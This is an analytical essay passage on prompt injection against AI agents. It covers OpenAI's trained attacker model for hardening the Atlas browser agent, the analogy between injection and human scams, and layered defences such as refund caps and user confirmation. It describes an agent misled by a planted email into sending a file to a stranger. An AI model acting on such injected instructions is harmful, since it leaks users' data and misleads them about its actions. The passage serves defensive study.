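The software developer Willison (2025) objects to the common argument that a defense is good enough if it works 99% of the time. Parameterized queries protect against SQL injection every time when programmers apply them correctly, and he argues that using databases would be unsafe if they worked only 99% of the time. Since attackers can keep trying, his standard is right for a safeguard that stands alone. It seems too strict for one layer among several, as long as another layer limits the damage and doesn't fail for the same reason.

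OpenAI gave this warning in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can click and type for the user. To find weaknesses before outsiders do, OpenAI trained another model to attack the agent. The attacking model tests an attack in a simulator, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and improves the attack. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked, and uses those attacks to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around the agent.

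This is adversarial training for an agent, and it relies on something no experimenter can do with a person, which is to repeat an attack a thousand times from the same starting point and read the target's thoughts after each attempt. Developers might therefore be able to make a machine more resistant than a person by finding weaknesses that would stay hidden in people. But the post gives no attack success rates from before and after the training, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

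### Scams as the human comparison for language systems

OpenAI writes that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering (manipulating people into giving away information or access), is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Researchers cite people as an example of robust image recognition, but people can still be scammed and manipulated, so an argument from human performance would make full robustness look less likely for language systems and agents.

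FAR.AI's essay cites cults as evidence that human-level intelligence isn't enough for robustness. Some members have lost their possessions, their freedom and even their lives because other people manipulated them, even though humans evolved partly in competition with others who tried to deceive them.

The evidence from scams is stronger in one respect than the evidence from vision, because humans evolved among liars but not among images computed to fool them. If people are still vulnerable to a threat their ancestors constantly faced, defending against it is probably difficult.

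But people's vulnerability doesn't show that the problem is impossible. Someone who trusted nobody would never be scammed but could hardly hold a job or buy a house, so trust is usually worth the risk. Some scams may therefore succeed because people follow a sensible policy of trusting others, not because a mind can't detect them. A machine with a narrow job can be more suspicious. For example, an agent that only summarizes email never has to follow instructions in the emails.

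OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) predicts that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist social engineering better than a human agent, though using such a model may not always be feasible or affordable. This prediction isn't based on an experiment. The Go program KataGo is a reason for caution because it played far better than any person but still lost most of its games against a program designed to exploit it.

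People's resistance to small changes in pixels is almost no evidence of how well a person or machine could resist a well-written lie, because attacks on language have no natural perturbation budget. An attacker who alters a photograph of a dog must leave most of it intact, or it becomes a different picture, but a scammer can write an entirely new email.

It is often easier to say what counts as a mistake, though. If a user asks for a summary of an email and the agent sends a file to a stranger, the agent has made a mistake whatever the email said. The answer is less clear if the user told the agent to do whatever the email required. OpenAI advises people to avoid such broad instructions. Narrower ones give an attacker fewer opportunities and make errors easier to recognize.

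The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to comparing prompt injection to scams, because training can help people recognize scams, whereas OpenAI has to find a technical solution to prompt injection. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users or suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do. The criticism is fair if a company uses the comparison to excuse a weak product. It is less fair to the engineering advice in OpenAI's March post, which uses the comparison to argue for restrictions that the developer has to build.

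The example in that post is a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to or threaten the worker, and the company expects some of them to succeed, so it caps refunds and uses software to flag suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends giving an AI agent the controls a human worker would need in the same position. The company may be a better human precedent for agents than the worker, since it can stay in business even though its staff sometimes believe a lie.

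A company that operates safely with employees who are easy to deceive is evidence that layers of defense can work around this weakness, but it doesn't show that the losses will be acceptable for every task. A refund limit caps the loss from one mistake, but no similar cap exists for a leaked medical record. According to The Decoder, using agents for banking or confidential documents is hard to justify until a more fundamental solution exists. Better resistance to manipulation would still be valuable for tasks like these, because the limits that make the agent safe may also prevent it from doing the job.

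Another common control is asking the user to approve an action, but this can fail when the agent does. If a planted instruction has misled the agent, the agent's explanation of the action may mislead the user too. A confirmation depends less on the agent if ordinary software shows the recipient and the exact information that would leave the account. OpenAI describes a similar safeguard that detects when the agent might send information from a conversation to a third party, then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for permission.
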